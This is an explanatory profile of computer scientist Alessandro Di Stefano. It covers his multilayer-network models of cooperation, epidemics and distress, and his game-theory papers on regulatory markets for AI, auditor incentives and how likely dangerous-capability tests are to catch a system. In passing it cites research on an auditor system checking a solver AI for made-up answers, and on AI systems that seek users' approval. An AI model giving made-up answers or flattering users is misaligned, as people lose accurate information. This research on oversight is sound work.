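# Alessandro Di Stefano: from network science to modelling AI governance

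## Who is Alessandro Di Stefano, and how did he come to Teesside?

Alessandro Di Stefano is an Associate Professor in Computer Science at Teesside University in Middlesbrough, in the north-east of England. He studies how people, companies and, lately, AI systems behave when the best choice for each depends on what the others do. In a group of papers on AI governance, he and his co-authors, including his Teesside colleague The Anh Han, model AI companies, auditors, regulators and users as players in a game. A safety rule works only if companies find it worthwhile to comply and whoever checks them finds it worthwhile to check properly. They use mathematics and simulation to work out when both conditions hold.

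Before working on AI, Di Stefano trained as a telecommunications engineer and spent most of his early career modelling cooperation, epidemics and social influence among people.

### Catania and Cambridge

Di Stefano earned a BSc in telecommunications engineering at the University of Catania, in Sicily, in 2009 and an MSc in 2012, according to Teesside University's research portal. He stayed on for a doctorate in systems engineering under Aurelio La Corte. His thesis, "Evolutionary Dynamics of Social Behaviours on Multilayer Networks", was about how behaviour spreads among people who meet in several settings, such as family and work.

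Sources differ on the date of Di Stefano's doctorate. The Complex Systems Society's profile from his Catania years, *Alessandro Di Stefano*, puts the viva (the oral examination) in December 2015. The Teesside portal lists an award date of 30 April 2016, although its biography of him gives the year as 2015. Most likely he passed in December and the university conferred the degree the following spring.

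Di Stefano's work with Pietro Liò, a computational biologist at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, predates his doctorate. They have worked together since 2012, and Di Stefano did internships there under Liò in 2014 and 2015. A newer profile, the Complex Systems Society's *Dr Alessandro Di Stefano*, describes his thesis as a collaboration with Cambridge.

After his doctorate he stayed at Catania for almost four years as a postdoctoral researcher. There he regularly wrote with Marialisa Scatà on cooperation, epidemics and the spread of distress through social networks. On his home page, *Alessandro Di Stefano*, he highlights seven publications from 2015 to 2020. Scatà, La Corte and Liò co-authored all seven, with Scatà as first author of four and Di Stefano of three. So the network research came from a stable team of four, with other people joining for particular papers.

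### The move to Teesside

He went from Catania to King's College London as a research associate and teaching assistant under Nishanth Sastry, and then to Cambridge as a research associate under Liò. He joined Teesside next, but none of his profiles gives the year.

The earliest firm evidence of Di Stefano at Teesside is from 8 September 2020, when that day's version of *A Novel Methodology for Designing Policies in Mobile Crowdsensing Systems* (Di Stefano, Scatà and colleagues) listed both Cambridge and Teesside as his affiliations. If his four years at Catania began at his viva, they ended in late 2019. His posts at King's and Cambridge must then have lasted about a year in total, or overlapped with the start of his post at Teesside.

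While a postdoc at Catania, Di Stefano was already collaborating with Claudio Angione, a computer scientist at Teesside. They co-authored a 2019 paper on chrono-nutrition, the study of when people eat. Angione had also gone from Catania to Teesside, a few years earlier. According to his author profile in The Conversation, he took a mathematics degree at Catania and a doctorate at Cambridge, and became a senior lecturer at Teesside in 2015. Di Stefano may well have come to Teesside through Angione, but that is a guess.

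The date of his promotion is also missing, but the possible range is narrower, and he was probably promoted after May 2025. A photo caption in Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence helps TaperedPlus raise roof* (22 May 2025) listed him as a senior lecturer, and by 2026 both the Teesside portal and the Complex Systems Society listed him as Associate Professor. His home page still gave the old title in December 2025, but the newest item in its news list dates from April 2024, so the page is weak evidence of his rank at that time.

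### Han, Bova and the turn to AI governance

Han joined Teesside in 2014, before Di Stefano, and is now a professor there. He wrote his doctoral thesis in Lisbon on intention recognition, commitments and the evolution of cooperation, and Teesside University lists "AI safety / AI race modelling" near the top of his interests. He also led the "AI Governance Modelling Workshop" project, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has funded since December 2023. He and Di Stefano therefore used the same method before they both worked on AI governance.

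The news list on Di Stefano's home page shows roughly when he changed subject. His new papers in 2021 and early 2022 were about clustering brain activity and detecting payment fraud. A paper on commitments among networks of technology firms followed in July 2022, and by May 2023 he was announcing work on regulatory markets for AI. In a regulatory market, government sets safety targets, and companies must hire licensed private regulators to check that the companies meet those targets. He has since continued to work on topics that have little to do with governance, writing with Han about detecting suicidal intent in social media posts and representing knowledge for naval warfare.

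Paolo Bova came to the subject from economics. He graduated from Cambridge in 2019 and joined Modeling Cooperation, a team of independent researchers who build models of competition over very powerful AI. The Foresight Institute's *Paolo Bova* lists the topic of the doctorate he was about to begin at Teesside as "Understanding dynamics of AI Safety development through behavioural and network modelling". Before that he had modelled the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI firms commit in advance to sharing any enormous profits they make. Di Stefano wrote *Both eyes open* (2023) with Bova and Han, on how governments should pay the private regulators in a regulatory market. *Journal of Physics: Complexity* published it in April 2024 under a slightly different title.

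Di Stefano supervised Bova's doctorate, at least in part. His research page names Bova first among the PhD students he is "supervising or co-supervising" at Teesside. For some other students he specifies that he is second supervisor or a member of the supervisory team, but he doesn't for Bova, so it is unclear whether he is the lead supervisor. He was also internal examiner for the theses of Markus Krellner (2023) and Zainab Alalawi (2024), who both later wrote a paper with him about users' trust in AI regulation, so the governance papers come from a fairly close group.

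Bova explains why he does this work in the Future of Life Institute's *Paolo Bova*. He writes that there could be little time to govern transformative AI if competitive pressure is strong, and that he worries about catastrophic and existential risks. Co-writing a paper with Bova does not mean that Di Stefano shares these reasons.

### Applied projects and professional service

Di Stefano spends a good part of his time at Teesside working with local industry. The largest project he leads is with TaperedPlus, a flat-roofing and insulation firm in nearby Stockton. It began with a feasibility study, from March to July 2024, for a tool that would extract technical requirements from documents and feed them into an automated design prototype. At the outset, Teesside University forecast in its project summary that the firm would gain 70 new contracts, worth over £600,000 in total.

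A longer project began in February 2025 and runs to 31 August 2027. It is a Knowledge Transfer Partnership, a British scheme that places a graduate in a company to work on a problem with university staff. Bdaily's *Entrepreneur reveals AI success on podcast* (2025) reports a grant of £270,000 over 30 months from the government agency Innovate UK. It names Sam Ojuri as the associate working with Di Stefano and Farzad Rahimian, a professor of digital engineering. The project aims to automate design work that staff have done by hand.

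From September 2023 to January 2026, he was a co-investigator alongside Angione in a partnership with the company CSX Carbon that applied deep learning to peatland restoration. Their colleague Annalisa Occhipinti led the project.

He also sits on the Council of the Complex Systems Society, the scholarly body for people who study systems with many interacting parts. The Council has 57 members and replaces 19 each year, according to the Complex Systems Society's *Society Governance*. A 12-member executive committee sits above it, so the seat is better read as a sign of standing in the field than as an executive job. He helped to run AMETHYST, a side meeting on game theory at the society's annual conference, in 2022, 2024 and 2025. The Complex Systems Society's *Satellite Programme* (2025) lists him and Han among the eight organisers of the 2025 meeting, held on 3 September.

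### His own words on AI policy

Di Stefano has written only briefly about AI policy under his own name. The closest he comes to a statement is a passage on his research page about FAIRGAME, a framework he built with five co-authors to study how LLM agents (large language models set up to make decisions) play games. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper Awards at ECAI 2025, the main European AI conference (ECAI 2025, *Paper Awards*, 2025). Di Stefano calls the framework "highly relevant for emerging AI safety, AI governance, and AI Act compliance". The AI Act is the European Union's main AI law. He expects such frameworks to matter more as governments and industries come to rely on autonomous systems, because they can expose hidden risks and biases before deployment.

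One of the people who built the test argues here for testing AI agents, but doesn't settle how strict the law should be, who should do the testing, or what should happen to a system that does badly.

His talk at the 2022 Conference on Complex Systems, "Bridging AI, Game Theory and Complex Networks for making inferences", was about method, judging by its title. In Roofing Today's *Roofing firm's AI project to revolutionise technical drawings*, he predicted "a major impact on TaperedPlus' efficiency and sustainability". Anything more specific about regulation appears only in the joint papers, whose conclusions he shares with his co-authors.

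### Evolutionary game theory in one small example

Nearly all of these papers, on networks and on governance alike, use evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when players copy others who earn more instead of reasoning out the best move. A small prisoner's dilemma shows how it works. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The numbers are what the player on the left earns.

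| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A player always gets more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The table becomes a crude model of a race between companies if "cooperate" means developing an AI system carefully and "defect" means cutting corners to get ahead.

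In a large well-mixed population, anyone may meet anyone else, with no network between them. If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *x* and so earns 3*x* on average. A defector earns an average of 5*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*. Defectors therefore earn 1 + *x* more than cooperators on average, which is positive for every possible value of *x*.

From time to time a player compares earnings with someone picked at random and may copy that person's strategy. A common version of this step, and the one Di Stefano and his co-authors used in their 2020 crowdsensing paper, is the Fermi rule. In its usual form, the chance of copying is

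1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's earnings − own earnings)))

where β sets how much earnings count. At β = 0 players copy by coin toss. When β is large they almost always copy the higher earner and almost never the lower one. Since defectors earn more at every value of *x*, copying runs on balance in one direction. Defection spreads until nobody cooperates, and average earnings slide from 3 to 1 along the way. Nobody has made a mistake at any step: each player who switched did so after seeing someone else do better.

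Luck also matters in a small population. Players sometimes copy a worse strategy, and occasionally try a new one without copying anyone, so the population never settles permanently. Modellers therefore report the stationary distribution, the share of time the population spends in each possible state in the long run. Suppose there are ten players, β is 0.1, and players try new strategies so rarely that one strategy always takes over before the next attempt. Then only two states matter, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. With the payoffs above, the population spends about 85% of its time in universal defection and 15% in universal cooperation. With twenty players, the split is roughly 96% to 4%, because a lone cooperator needs a longer run of luck for cooperation to spread through a larger population.

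An 85% share for defection means that an imaginary population spends 85% of its time defecting, given the payoffs, copying rule and value of β that the modeller chose. It does not mean that 85% of real companies would cut corners, or that any given company would do so with that probability.

Defectors' success also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone meets everyone. In such a well-mixed population, cooperators can't keep to themselves, so defectors can always find them. Real people mostly deal with the same family, friends and colleagues. Di Stefano and colleagues wanted to know what happens to cooperation when players meet only their neighbours, on several networks at once.

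## What did his research on social networks find?

In Di Stefano's simulations, people who interact only with their neighbours often end up cooperating in a game where a well-mixed population would defect. Cooperation emerges sooner when neighbours are alike. He and his co-authors published that result in 2015, using no real-world data. They later applied similar models to epidemics, distress, diet and traffic reports.

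### Two layers of one person's life

A multiplex network links the same people in several layers, such as family, work and online contact. Suppose Maria cooperates with her colleagues by doing her share of the dull jobs. Three of her four friends outside work also do their share in their own jobs. The fourth, Luca, doesn't, and he is doing better than she is. Luca has never met Maria's colleagues, but his example may change how she treats them. A model with only a work layer would leave out his influence.

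Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. Di Stefano and his co-authors score the similarity of two people as 1 / (1 + δ), where δ is the difference between them. Identical people score 1, people who differ by 1 score 0.5, and people who differ by 8 score about 0.11.

### Homophily and cooperation

In *Quantifying the Role of Homophily in Human Cooperation*, Di Stefano, Scatà and colleagues (2015) put 1,000 simulated people on a three-layer network. *PLoS ONE* published the paper two months before Di Stefano's viva, and it covers much the same subject as his thesis title, so it is probably the best short guide to his doctoral research. He is first and corresponding author, but all seven authors claim equal credit, and the paper lists each of them under every task, from designing the experiments to writing up, so it doesn't show what he contributed individually.

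Each layer is a scale-free network, in which most people have a few links and a handful of "hubs" have many. Earlier researchers had found that cooperation does well on such networks. People play only the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator gives up some of their own payoff to give the other player a larger benefit, while a defector gives up nothing and provides no benefit.

At each step, the computer picks a player and adds up what that player earns against all neighbours in one layer. It then picks a neighbour from another layer and adds up that person's earnings there. The player copies the neighbour with probability

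η × 1 / (1 + e^(−(neighbour's earnings − own earnings) / (δ × K)))

This is the Fermi rule with two additions. *K* is the usual noise term, and the larger it is, the less earnings matter. The first addition is δ, the difference between the two people, which multiplies the noise. The second is η, which falls from 1 to 0.1 as more of the player's contacts in the other layer behave as the player already does, so the player becomes less likely to change behaviour.

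Some made-up numbers show the size of these effects. Suppose Luca earns 2 more than Maria, and *K* is 1. Three of her four friends behave as she does, so if all four count equally, η is 1 − 0.9 × ¾, or 0.325. (In the actual model, contacts count for more if the player can reach them by many short routes.) Maria then has a 29% chance of copying Luca if δ is 1, and an 18% chance if δ is 8. If all four friends were shirkers, η would be 1, and her chance of copying a similar Luca would rise to 88%.

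Because the links never change, homophily affects whom people imitate but not whom they know. The formula implies that similarity makes people more likely to imitate someone only when that person earns more, although Di Stefano and colleagues describe the effect as a greater inclination to imitate those who resemble them. If Luca earned 2 *less* than Maria, she would copy him 4% of the time if they were alike and 14% if they were not. Similarity makes people respond more strongly to differences in earnings. This favours whoever is doing well nearby, whether or not they cooperate. On a scale-free network, that person is presumably often a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators.

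Di Stefano and his co-authors compared a low-homophily population with a high-homophily one. Both settled within 200 rounds. With high homophily, cooperation spread faster and cooperators formed larger groups, while with low homophily defectors lasted longer. The main result is the difference in speed, which they show in coloured plots without saying how many rounds were saved.

They also found that cooperation spread faster when one layer was more strongly tied to the others than when all the ties between layers were equal. They conclude that a dominant layer aligns behaviour in the other layers. But the unequal ties, with strengths of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, were also stronger on average (0.5) than the equal ties, which were all 0.4. This might explain the difference just as well.

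It also matters who cooperates first. The 2015 paper sets out how to choose a "critical mass" of first cooperators, a small group of influential people who resemble those around them. In a companion paper, *Combining evolutionary game theory and network theory to analyze human cooperation patterns*, Scatà, Di Stefano and colleagues (2016) found that the position of the first cooperators can partly offset the effect of homophily.

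It is unclear how far these results apply to real people. The similarity scores in the 2015 paper are random draws from a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 for "low" homophily and 1 for "high", so the two populations differ in how widely the scores vary and perhaps not in how alike people are on average. The copying rule is also an assumption, and such details can change the outcome. In the 2015 model, people earn in one layer and copy from another. Most earlier work on multiplex networks had found that cooperation does best when people copy the same partners they play with, but Inaba and Akiyama (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, found cases where it did better when the group people played with and the group they copied differed in scope.

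### Epidemics, distress and diet

The Catania group then moved from studying cooperation to studying other things that spread between people. Di Stefano is second author, after Scatà, on the two papers about epidemics and distress, which combine simulation with real data. He is first author on the diet paper, which has no data on the workers it is about.

Scatà, Di Stefano and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Awareness in Modeling Epidemic Spreading*, simulated a disease and awareness of it spreading together through a two-layer network of 1,000 people. Aware people take precautions and so catch the disease less easily, but their attention fades with time. The disease had to be more infectious to cause an outbreak than it would in a population where everyone is equally susceptible. According to the abstract, the model helps "especially under critical economic conditions",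 but in the simulations this advantage shrank as economic conditions got worse. The researchers argue that poor places most need better awareness.

They also applied the model to real data on the Zika virus, treating each of 56 countries as a single node. They combined case counts with GDP, personality surveys and Google searches for "Zika" between April 2015 and June 2016. The infection rate they calculated was lower than the recorded one for Brazil and higher for most other countries. They attributed this to awareness, which was high in Brazil and low elsewhere, and counted the result as agreeing with the model. This is weak support, because a model that underestimates some rates and overestimates others may lack something important, and the country data did not include climate or the range of the mosquitoes that carry the virus.

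In *Quantifying the propagation of distress and mental disorders in social networks*, Scatà, Di Stefano and colleagues (2018) simulated the spread of suicidal thoughts. They assumed that someone who becomes aware of suicide may also take an interest in a related subject, which might go along with the contagion, as detailed reporting of a suicide does, or work against it, as a prevention campaign does. In the simulation, more people picked up suicidal thoughts in the first case than in the second, but the difference mostly vanished when attention faded quickly.

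The authors then built a population of 400 from categories of online messages about suicide, and added Google searches from two months before to two months after the actor Robin Williams died in August 2014. The pattern was similar for searches on "suicide" and "suicide prevention". But search totals don't track individuals, so they can't show whose thinking changed or why.

Other research offers better evidence for the premise that distress passes between peers. *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks* followed more than 700,000 people from 860 Finnish schools. Those with peers who had a diagnosed mental disorder were more likely to be diagnosed later themselves, especially in the first year of follow-up, and the risk was higher for those with several such peers. This finding is an association, and it does not show whether awareness helps or harms.

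In *Social dynamics modeling of chrono-nutrition* (2019), Di Stefano, Scatà and colleagues simulated 100 shift workers in two layers. The workers play the snowdrift game, in which a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other player does. They cooperate by eating healthily and defect by, for instance, choosing high-fat meals. Each worker's diet is the input to a model of human metabolism and eleven species of gut bacteria, and the result influences the worker's later choices. After the first round of feedback, nearly everyone cooperated. After the second and third, behaviour fluctuated and defectors outnumbered cooperators.

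The authors say they expected this of shift workers, whose habits change faster than their gut bacteria can adapt. However, a random number generator produced most of the diets, and their seven listed simulation steps don't include work schedules or mealtimes. The connection with shift work is their interpretation of the fluctuations.

### Paying people to behave well

In all these papers, the modeller mostly observes how a population behaves. From 2020, Di Stefano also worked on models in which someone outside the population pays for good behaviour and wants to spend the money well.

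The first case was mobile crowdsensing, in which an app gathers information from its users' phones. Waze, for example, collects drivers' reports of accidents and closed roads. An app that pays by the number of reports also rewards careless and false ones. Di Stefano, as first author, and five colleagues wanted to base payment partly on how each user behaves towards others.

They first expanded the 2015 test, which had used one game, one type of network and a fixed number of layers. This time 200 simulated users played four games, ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to a "harmony game" in which cooperating is always the better choice. The users played on scale-free networks, random networks where people have similar numbers of links, and "small-world" networks of tight clusters.

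Scale-free networks produced the most cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators and defectors coexisted on the random and small-world networks, with defectors ahead on the small-world network. Di Stefano and his co-authors attribute these differences to the shape of the groups that cooperators form. On a scale-free network, cooperators gather around hubs in one large block, with few members exposed to defectors. On a random network they split into many small groups that are vulnerable to defectors, and on a small-world network cooperation doesn't spread beyond its clusters. Higher homophily raised cooperation in all four games on the scale-free network. In the snowdrift game on random networks, seven layers produced more cooperation than two.

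From these simulations they calculated a reputation score for each user by taking the share of interactions in which the user cooperated and dividing it by the average share for all users. They report scores of 0.85 to 1 on the scale-free network and mostly 0 to 0.4 on the others. Scores defined this way should average 1 on any network, so the published figures look more like the share before that division.

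They then applied the method to real Waze data, counting two drivers as neighbours if they had sent reports in the same area and period. A report counted as cooperation if its rating was above average. Di Stefano and colleagues conclude that their method separates good contributors from bad ones better than the existing methods they compared it with. It may, but the above-average rule will mark some reports as uncooperative however honest the drivers are. The researchers calculated payments for reports that drivers had already sent, so only a trial could show whether drivers would report more accurately under the new scheme.

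Di Stefano's research then moved from app users to companies. He lists among his joint works "Shake on It", a paper from the 2022 Conference on Artificial Life about how commitments affect coordination between firms in a network. In models of this kind, a commitment is typically an agreement that players make before the game, with a penalty for breaking it. The paper combined commitments, a theme of Han's doctoral thesis, with networks, the theme of Di Stefano's, and applied them to technology firms.

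*Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2022) deals most directly with how much it costs to encourage good behaviour. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Di Stefano is second of the four authors and Han is last. *Chaos, Solitons & Fractals* published the paper in February 2023.

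Players in the model offer either 60% of the sum or 10%, and either accept anything or refuse the low offer. The authors chose 60% as a hard case, because fair offers were then about as rare as they ever became, and they checked the results with an even split. An outside investor can add a bonus to the earnings of players who make fair offers, those who refuse unfair ones, or only those who do both. The investor can step in when the rewarded behaviour is rare in the whole population or in one neighbourhood, or can pay only the best-connected players.

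Cimpeanu and colleagues ran these schemes on scale-free networks of 2,000 players for 500,000 generations, and compared the results with earlier work in which everyone had an equal place in the network. "Social diversity" in the title means that some players have far more links than others. In these networks, the investor could get good results with less information and looser rules about who qualifies. Paying the hubs saved more money, but only if the investor accepted less fairness.

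The model assumes that the investor can see for free whether a candidate for the bonus behaves fairly. A government that wants companies to develop AI safely has to pay an inspector to check whether they do, and the inspector may be tempted to cut corners too.

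## What do his models say about paying auditors and testing for danger?

A private regulator that earns the same for a careless check as for a thorough one has little reason to be thorough. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han compare two ways for a government to change that. It can pay a bounty for each unsafe company the regulator catches, or make a standing payment that the regulator loses if it misses one. They conclude that bounties fail, because a regulator good enough to deter companies from being unsafe would have none to catch and so would earn no bounties.

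The same three authors later modelled how likely tests are to reveal a dangerous AI system in time. Both papers are theoretical, and their numbers illustrate an argument and do not come from real auditors or companies.

### The race between companies

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, had already modelled companies racing for a large prize. Working safely costs a little and takes longer. An unsafe company works *s* times as fast and so beats a safe rival, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Two companies that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

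Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the prize is far larger than any other payoff. Two unsafe companies finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their winnings only if they avoid disaster. They therefore do better than two safe companies when 1.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, or when the risk is below about 0.33. Above that, both would gain if both worked safely. But a safe company that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, so copying favours unsafe work until the risk reaches about 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these two risks the dilemma zone, which in general runs from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*).

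Both the 2023 preprint and the journal version of *Both eyes open* print these conditions the wrong way round. They define *p* as 1 minus the risk and state that society prefers safety when *p* is greater than 1/*s*, when it should be less. As printed, the two conditions leave no dilemma zone. The mistake seems to be in the text and not in the calculations, because the paper correctly places its main example, with a risk of 0.6 and a speed advantage of 1.5, inside the zone.

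### What a good regulator changes

The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators, and every company must use a regulator. The regulators choose first. A high-quality regulator invests in tools and staff and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality one invests nothing and catches none. A company that gets caught has to slow to half the safe speed, which leaves it with a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

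Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to work safely. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a good regulator. The table shows what a company earns on average per round of the race in the main example, where the prize is worth 100 per round and safety costs 1.

| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor regulator, work safely** | 49 | −1 |
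| **Poor regulator, work unsafely** | 60 | 30 |
| **Good regulator, work safely** | 49 | 39 |
| **Good regulator, work unsafely** | 44 | 25 |

(The journal's payoff formula leaves out the speed advantage where an unsafe company beats a safe one. These figures put it back, as the original race model requires.)

Under a poor regulator, the companies are again in a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe work has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 49. A good regulator reverses this, giving safe work the higher payoff regardless of the rival's choice. A company that can tell good regulators from poor ones therefore does best by working safely only under a good one.

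In the model, good regulators lose money (a profit of −1) while poor ones break even (0), because skilled staff are expensive and companies may pay more to a regulator they expect to go easy on them. The government can't tell in advance which regulators are good, and paying them all the same flat sum would leave the gap in profit unchanged.

### Bounties and vigilant incentives

Bova, Di Stefano and Han call the standing payment a "vigilant incentive". (The journal version renames bounties "adversarial incentives" and regulators "auditors".) With a payment *g* of 1.2 for each company regulated, regulators earn the following:

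| Companies are... | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Always unsafe** | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| **Safe only under a good regulator** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In this example the bounty is too small. Even if every company is unsafe, a good regulator collects 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 on average, which doesn't cover its cost of 1. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover it.

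Bounties generally fail because of the problem in the bottom row. When companies are safe only under a good regulator, that regulator catches no one and loses 1, however large the bounty is. A regulator that expects this will not invest.

The authors argue that spending more on bounties would not reduce risk, but the simulations they show all use a bounty of 1.2. A larger bounty might occasionally help. When all regulators are bad, companies that behave only under good regulators act the same as companies that never behave, so the population can drift from one type to the other. A large enough bounty would then attract good regulators, until companies learned to behave under them.

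Vigilant incentives reverse the bottom row. A good regulator keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while a poor one loses the payment and earns nothing. For this to work, *g* must be greater than

(*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of poor and good regulators without the payment, and *p*ₗ is the poor regulator's detection rate. Here the answer is 1, so 1.2 is enough. If poor regulators caught half of unsafe companies, the government would have to pay more than 1.33.

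The top row shows a weakness of vigilant incentives. If companies become safe whichever regulator they have, a poor regulator receives the full 1.2 and spends nothing on checking. Regulators then check less, and unsafe companies return. This is why some regulators in the simulations stay poor even in the dilemma zone, although good regulators are far more common than under bounties.

Combining the two schemes does not help. When a tenth of the money goes to bounties, the vigilant incentive becomes slightly less effective, and when a fifth does, the market for good regulation collapses. The authors warn that a reputation system could have the same effect as a bounty if it gave the best ratings to regulators who caught the most companies. They do not object to ordinary "bug bounties", which companies offer to outsiders who find flaws in their software, because companies are not usually punished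 for those flaws.

A similar problem arises in training AI systems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which cites *Both eyes open*, models one AI system that solves problems and another, the auditor, that decides whether to check the answers. Harsher penalties make the solver behave better, but then the auditor has less reason to check. To counter this, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues keep adjusting both systems' rewards during training. In programming tests on a small language model, this reduced made-up answers by as much as 52%.

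### Over-regulation, and whose welfare counts

Regulators can also be too strict, slowing companies down when society would gain from letting them take the risk. These papers call this over-regulation. Bova, Di Stefano and Han find that a detection rate of about 0.6 works best, because companies then start to work safely at roughly the level of risk where society starts to want them to. With the payoffs above, the two levels match exactly at a rate of about 0.65. A higher rate deters companies from risks that society would accept, and a very generous payment keeps good regulators in business where they only slow companies down.

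Bova, Di Stefano and Han also compare the regulatory market with a government that inspects companies itself at the same detection rate. The government stops all unsafe work in the dilemma zone, but it also punishes companies outside the zone. Private regulators mostly stop policing companies outside the zone, because a good regulator loses 0.57 when companies are unsafe regardless of what it does. The researchers see this as a strong advantage of the market, because governments rarely know how risky a new technology is.

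The strength of the case for auditing depends on what "society" means. In the basic model, society's welfare is the companies' total earnings, and a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. One purely illustrative example uses large language models with an average disaster risk of 50% and a fourfold speed advantage. With that advantage, risks below 1 − 1/4, or 75%, count as worth taking, so auditing would mostly bring over-regulation.

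That conclusion changes when the model includes harm to outsiders. If the harm is a fifth as large as the benefit of getting new AI sooner, over-regulation is no longer an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile. This also weakens the case against direct government inspection, whose main fault in the basic model was over-regulation. The basic model is a poor guide to how strict a regulator should be with AI that might harm the public on a large scale.

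### What a regulatory market would need

A vigilant incentive works only if the government finds out when a regulator has missed something, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only some misses, a poor regulator would keep its payment the rest of the time. At a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of misses for good regulation to pay better. Raising the payment to 2, twice the regulator's cost, lowers that threshold to 50% but also increases the danger of over-regulation.

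The authors accept that governments would need to understand the latest AI systems and monitor incidents independently. They describe regulatory markets as a complement to government regulation. A government might well find it easier to notice an accident than to inspect every system beforehand, but some violations may cause no visible harm for years.

Another objection is that a few large AI companies may plan ahead instead of copying whoever earns more. Bova, Di Stefano and Han raise this themselves and reply that evolutionary game theory is still a useful first approximation, partly because it has close ties to reinforcement learning and to simulations of many interacting agents. They answer the objection better elsewhere in the paper by solving the game for players with perfect foresight. Regulators still choose low quality under bounties and high quality under a sufficient vigilant incentive,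 so the main result doesn't depend on imitation.

In the model, having 10 AI companies instead of 50 makes their behaviour more erratic and vigilant incentives less effective. This is a problem because the scheme is aimed at the handful of companies building the most advanced systems. Having only 10 regulators makes no difference, but the model leaves out competition between regulators, so it can't show whether a few large ones would become complacent.

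Companies in the model also cannot shop around for a lenient regulator. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies the ability to do so as the main flaw in current American proposals for private oversight, under which developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that may approve up to five private verifiers, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged a risk.

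Bova, Di Stefano and Han concede part of this point, noting that if companies can reward regulators for approving their systems, those rewards may outweigh anything the government offers.

Later research does not always take up the question of pay. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) cites the paper as work on rewarding auditors, but takes the auditing as given and studies whether users would choose a careful AI system over one that seeks their approval.

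### How likely are tests to catch a dangerous system?

In *Both eyes open*, the authors choose the detection rate. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) looks more closely at what makes detection likely. It models dangerous capability tests, which check whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. These tests examine what a system can do, not how carefully a company works, so the results can't be used directly in the earlier model.

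The model places all dangers on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and estimates how dangerous a system is by the highest level that any test detects. It assumes no false positives, so if a test detects danger at level 4, the system is at least that dangerous. The estimate is a lower bound because tests can miss abilities that the system has.

How far it falls short depends on the test sensitivity *r*(*u*), the rate at which tests detect danger around level *u*. If the system's true level is *T*, the chance that the estimate is no higher than *y* is

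F(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *T*.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between *y* and *T*. The estimate stays at *y* or below only if all these tests miss, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as their total sensitivity grows.

Suppose a government wants to know when AI systems pass level 5, and systems eventually reach level 10. Bova and colleagues compare a stronger and a weaker set of tests. They show the tests' sensitivities only in a graph, but values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. The table gives the chance of never noticing that systems have passed level 5.

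| | Stronger tests | Weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Same sensitivity up to level 10** | e^(−10), or almost 0 | e^(−2.5), or 0.08 |
| **Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6** | e^(−2.4), or 0.09 | e^(−0.9), or 0.41 |

Even the weaker tests do well if they cover the whole range, because they have many chances to detect the crossing. When coverage ends just above the threshold, they miss it about 40% of the time. The stronger tests still usually detect it, but they estimate higher levels poorly. With a sensitivity of 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, their average estimate for a system at level 10 would be about 6.4. If the government had set its threshold above level 6, either set of tests would miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

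Bova and colleagues recommend starting early and dividing the testing budget between the threshold and the current level of danger. If all testing were concentrated around the threshold, nobody would see systems approaching it, and governments would have less time to prepare. Testing only near the current level makes estimates fall further behind as systems improve. Starting late means building more tests in less time, with less knowledge of the trend.

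They also simulate a race in which companies cut spending on new tests as competition grows. Estimates are accurate while the early tests still cover the systems being built, then suddenly become much too low. Because the simulation assumes these cuts, the result is a warning about their effects, not evidence that companies are making them.

Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't fit on one scale, and a system with several moderate abilities, such as long-term planning and deception, may be more dangerous than one that is very good at a single thing. Real tests also produce false alarms. The researchers looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test advanced AI systems, but could not yet work out the test sensitivity from them.

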